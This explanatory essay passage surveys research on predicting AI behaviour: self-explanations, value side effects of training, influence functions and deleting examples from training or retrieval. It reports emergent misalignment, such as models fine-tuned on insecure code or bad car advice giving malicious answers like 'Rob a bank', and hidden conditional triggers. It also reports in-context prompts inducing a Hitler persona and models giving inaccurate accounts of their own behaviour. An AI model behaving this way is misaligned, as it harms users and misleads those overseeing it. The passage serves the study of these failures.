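The manager could ask the assistant to explain its decisions. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether a model's explanations help an observer predict its answer to a changed question, such as "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" after "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" The explanations helped both human observers and language models. On average, they raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for the weaker of two language models used as observers and by about 15 for the stronger. Some of this gain may come from guessing more often, because the language models could decline to predict. Without an explanation, the weaker one was right only 40.5% of the time on one kind of yes-or-no question, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

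Explanations were less useful for strange behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that models' ordinary explanations of their unusual behaviours and mistakes did not help five other language models predict what would change the behaviour. Training the models to explain themselves helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. An explanation of a routine answer may help simply because it lists facts that also matter for the next question, while a mistake may have a cause that the model's explanation leaves out.

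General questions about an agent's character are also a poor guide to how it will behave. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' statements about how they would behave predicted their actual behaviour with a score of 0.24. Other models' statements about their own behaviour predicted the same model's behaviour better, with a score of 0.35. A model's account of itself may therefore contain little beyond general knowledge of how AI systems behave.

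It may work better to ask about the facts a decision depends on. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compared models' stated probabilities with their decisions. For the most capable models, the link was strong enough to predict decisions in subject areas and under kinds of instruction that the researchers had not used to fit their predictions. The link was weaker for less capable models. So the manager might learn more by asking "How likely is the auditor to reject this claim?" about several claims than by asking "Are you strict about receipts?"

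### Predicting how one value affects others

Developers can also try to predict behaviour from measurements. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* describes ADeLe, a system that predicts whether a model will succeed at a specific new task. Values are harder to predict than abilities, because training a model on one value can have unexpected side effects. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* cites earlier work in which models trained to be more empathetic became more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

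That paper measured such effects for 66 values taken from Claude's constitution. The researchers trained copies of four open models on one value at a time, using two training methods, and then tested each copy on scenarios in which two values supported different actions. A language model rated how well the chosen action fitted each value, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a score from 0 to 1 for every value. They analysed the 49 values for which they had enough data from both training methods.

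Let *a* be the score for some value before training and *a′* the score after training on another value. The effect of the training is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rose, and G = (a′ − a) / a if it fell.

Suppose a model scores 0.6 for honesty. If training it on kindness raises this to 0.8, G is 0.5, because the training closed half of the gap to the maximum score of 1. If the score falls to 0.3, G is −0.5, because the model lost half of its original score. The results for each model and training method form a matrix with 49 rows for the trained values and 66 columns for the tested ones.

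The researchers tried to predict this matrix before any of the training on single values. They represented each value as a list of numbers and assumed that training on one value would help another more if their lists were similar. In one version, the numbers came from a written description of the value. In others, they came from inside the model, for example from the difference between its internal activity, or *activations*, on answers that supported the value and on answers that opposed it. The researchers then ranked the pairs of values by similarity and by G. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.45 for the best methods based on activations and 0.05 for written descriptions.

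Even an ideal measure of this kind could not reach 1, because similarity is the same in both directions, whereas training on kindness may affect honesty more than training on honesty affects kindness. The researchers estimated the maximum at 0.89 by comparing each matrix with a symmetric version of itself.

These correlations are easier to interpret as how often a predictor correctly says which of two effects from the matrix is larger. If the scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.45 means it is right about 65% of the time. The figure is about 52% for written descriptions, barely better than chance, and about 86% at the ceiling. The activations therefore contain useful information, but a developer who relied on them would still make many mistakes. They also predict averages over many scenarios, which is much easier than predicting one decision about one hall.

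The failure of written descriptions matters for agents that work from stated principles. The same text software made substantially better predictions when the researchers used it on example answers instead of descriptions. Examples of a value in practice are evidently a better guide to the effects of training on it than its name is.

### Narrow lessons that spread

The best-known surprise from training is *emergent misalignment*. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect and also produced it by training on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o trained on wrong car advice suggested "Rob a bank" when asked for ways to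 make money quickly. Training on correct advice did not have this effect.

The training examples did not require such a broad change, because "give bad advice about cars" would have explained them. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) showed that a model can learn only the narrow behaviour if training adds a penalty to encourage it. Without the penalty, training favours the general version, which fits the examples better and is more robust to small disturbances. As with the receipts and the sales team, the examples were consistent with more than one behaviour, and the learner's own tendencies determined which one it learned.

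The general form of the misbehaviour looks like an abstraction. Wang and colleagues found a feature inside GPT-4o, associated with toxic characters, that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Amplifying it made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned ones. But misbehaviour can also depend on similarity to the training examples, and standard tests can miss it when it does. *Conditional misalignment* reports that models trained on a mixture with only 5% insecure code still misbehaved when asked to format their answers as Python strings, which made the request look like the training data.

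Some internal measurements give early warning of misalignment. The toxic-character feature that Wang and colleagues found sometimes revealed a problem before tests of the model's answers did. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on the test questions before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Such methods still depend on choosing the right questions. Wang and colleagues also found their feature by studying models they already knew to be misaligned, so it might not reveal a different kind of failure.

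Most of these training sets consisted entirely of wrong answers written by a language model, whereas ordinary records of human decisions are more varied. When Wang and colleagues trained on text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the model was already slightly misaligned before training or slightly incoherent after it. A few careless approvals in an expense record are therefore unlikely to make an assistant malicious, though it can still learn to be careless from them.

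### The same surprise from examples in the input

Emergent misalignment can also occur when a model's weights stay the same. Afonin and colleagues showed that narrow bad examples in a prompt can change a model's answers to unrelated questions. To investigate what causes this, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about either money or extreme sports, then asked it questions that were mostly about other things. The advice appeared as an assistant's earlier answers in one condition and, word for word, as documents to consult in the other.

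Presenting the financial advice as earlier answers rather than as documents made misaligned answers 30.0 percentage points more common. For the sports advice, the difference was 31.6 points. With documents, the rate stayed below 1%. In a further test, telling the model to continue in the style of the documents raised the rate from 0% to 68%, but the same kind of instruction had no such effect when the documents gave safe advice. The effect therefore required both bad examples and a reason to treat them as behaviour to continue.

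The effect also varied by model. It was smaller in Grok 4.1 and absent in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5. Surprising generalization can therefore come from a prompt as well as from changes to a model's weights, but developers cannot assume that every model will generalize so broadly from its prompt.

Berczi, Kim and colleagues produced a similar change with harmless examples (*In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*). They gave Llama 3.3 70B questions and answers containing facts about Adolf Hitler's life, such as where he was born, without naming him. After about six facts, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time. After about ten, it nearly always did, and its alignment score on unrelated questions had fallen from about 92 to 53 out of 100. GPT-4.1 also took on the identity, but its alignment score fell much less.

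Three other sets of facts, about German cities, Israeli dishes and birds, had produced broad changes through fine-tuning in earlier research but had almost no effect in context, even with up to 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues think that examples in context produce broad changes only when they point to a character the model already knows well. If so, fine-tuning can produce some broad changes that a prompt cannot.

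Liu and colleagues also tested retrieval, which is closer to how an expense assistant would use its records. The system retrieved eight documents from a collection that was half harmful and half safe. When the model treated the documents as evidence, it gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of relevant questions about finance and 2.6% about sports. These rates rose to 18.8% and 54.5% when it was instructed to treat the documents as behaviour to continue. On the broader set of questions, the finance documents led to only 4.5% misaligned answers with that instruction, which was not significantly different from the 0% without it.

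In this test, bad records mainly affected the subjects they were about. But an agent that learns from demonstrations is meant to continue the behaviour they show, so a developer can't remove the risk just by labelling the manager's decisions as evidence. That label would better suit other text the assistant reads, such as invoices and emails from suppliers.

### Whether a displayed record caused the answer

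A retrieval-augmented assistant can show the auditor the past claims it looked up. This list accurately records what entered the model's input, but it does not show how the model used those claims. In the retrieval test, the same eight documents led to very different rates of unsafe answers under different instructions, so no one could have explained the difference from the documents alone.

To check whether the trade-fair stand caused the assistant to approve the hall, the auditor can remove the stand from the record, or change its label from "approved" to "queried", and run the decision again. She would need several runs of each version because a language model's answers can vary. If the assistant still approves the hall every time, the stand was probably not necessary for the approval.

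Removing records one at a time can also understate their importance. Suppose the manager had approved two identical trade-fair stands. In the GCM with a sensitivity of 2, the probability of approving the hall would be 0.87. Removing either record would lower it only to 0.78, but removing both would lower it to almost zero. An auditor who tested the records separately might conclude that neither mattered much. She would also have to decide whether the search should replace a removed record with the next closest claim, because the replacement could change the answer too.

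For a trained model there is no list of records to start from. Researchers can instead estimate each training example's *influence*, meaning how the model would have changed if training had given that example slightly more weight. For a behaviour φ and an example z, the usual formula is

influence = −∇φ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

Here ∇ℓ(z) describes how changing each weight would change the model's error on the example, and ∇φ describes how it would change the behaviour. The minus sign reflects that training moves the weights in the direction that reduces error. H describes how sharply each change would raise the error on the training data as a whole, so H⁻¹ gives more importance to changes that would raise it only a little. In a model with billions of weights, H is far too large to calculate, so researchers have to approximate it.

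In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) estimated which training text most influenced a model's answers, using models with up to 52 billion parameters. In larger models, the influential text was related to the answer in more abstract ways. But influence fell almost to zero when the key phrases appeared in the opposite order from the prompt and answer. This is consistent with the difficulty fine-tuned models have in recalling a fact in the reverse of the order they learned it.

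An influence score is only an estimate. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that the scores performed poorly in most of their tests. They attribute this to approximation errors and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged. More fundamentally, they point out that a change in a model's weights does not always correspond to a change in its behaviour.

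### What happens when someone removes an example

The most direct check on an influence score is to remove the example and retrain the model. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) did this with groups of examples in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They trained the model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained the model 12 times for each comparison, varying the random starting values and data order.

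| Examples removed before retraining | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random fifth | about 45% |
| The most influential fifth | about 40% |
| The least influential fifth | almost 55% |

The scores were therefore informative. In another test, compared with training on a random tenth of the examples, training on only the most influential tenth raised the misalignment rate by about 20 percentage points, and training on only the least influential tenth lowered it by about 20 points.

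Removing influential examples, however, did little to repair the behaviour. Taking out 1,180 of the worst examples lowered the rate by five points, because thousands of others taught much the same lesson. Training on a random 5% of the advice produced roughly the full effect. An example's importance depends on what the other examples leave undecided. 2% of contrary examples largely undid what Baines and colleagues' documents had taught, because only those examples distinguished the two possible rules.

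These experiments also measured average rates after removing large groups of examples, so they do not show that anyone can trace a single answer to a single example. The influence scores did not transfer well between models. For career and education advice, two models' rankings of the same examples were sometimes negatively correlated, whereas rankings from different training runs of one model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Paulo and colleagues could not fully explain what made an example influential. Clearly wrong and overconfident advice tended to score higher, but selecting examples by those qualities worked less well than selecting them by score.

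A developer can also add good examples instead of retraining without the bad ones. Wang and colleagues restored a model trained on insecure code with only 200 examples of harmless behaviour, but the results from *Conditional misalignment* are a reason to check whether bad behaviour returns when a request resembles the original training data. Good examples in the prompt are less dependable. Berczi and colleagues tried them on GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning it on the facts about Hitler. The examples recovered 68% of the lost alignment when the model had been fine-tuned for two passes through the training data, but only 14% after five.

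Deleting a record from a retrieval store takes effect at the next search and requires no retraining. Published tests that delete one record at a time and compare an agent's answers are hard to find, so the practical benefit is unclear. The deletion is also incomplete if the assistant has stored a summary of the record or later decisions based on it, because it can infer the same rule from those. If a developer has fine-tuned the model on the same claims, their effect on the weights also remains.

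### Where each kind of behaviour is easier to foresee

Exemplar-based behaviour is easiest to predict when several close records agree. If the manager receives another taxi fare identical to the one she approved, the GCM predicts approval with a probability above 99% at both sensitivities used earlier. Its prediction for the hall, however, changes with the sensitivity. Someone who knows the record can therefore predict the decision on the taxi fare without knowing the model's settings.

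Prediction becomes harder as the store grows, even though more records usually mean closer matches. A person can remember seven claims but not 7,000, and cannot easily tell which of them a search based on hundreds of numbers will rank as closest. A developer could help by letting the manager enter an imaginary claim and see which records the search returns, though she would still have to learn how the model uses them.

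Behaviour that follows a written rule is easier to predict in cases far from the examples. The 400-dollar rule, for example, settles a 50,000-dollar claim, though no past claim comes close to that amount. This advantage shrinks when a rule uses terms that need interpretation, such as "reasonable" or "acceptable to the auditor", and largely disappears when the abstraction exists only in a model's weights. For example, nobody could have deduced from reading a file of bad car advice that a model trained on it would recommend robbing a bank.

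The two ways of generalizing also call for different checks after a change. In an exemplar-based assistant, a new record mostly affects similar claims, so a tester should start with those, then try claims far from every record, where a single isolated example can decide the answer. In an abstracting model, a new lesson may affect cases that look nothing like the examples behind it, so the tester needs a wide range of unrelated cases, including some worded or formatted like the training data.
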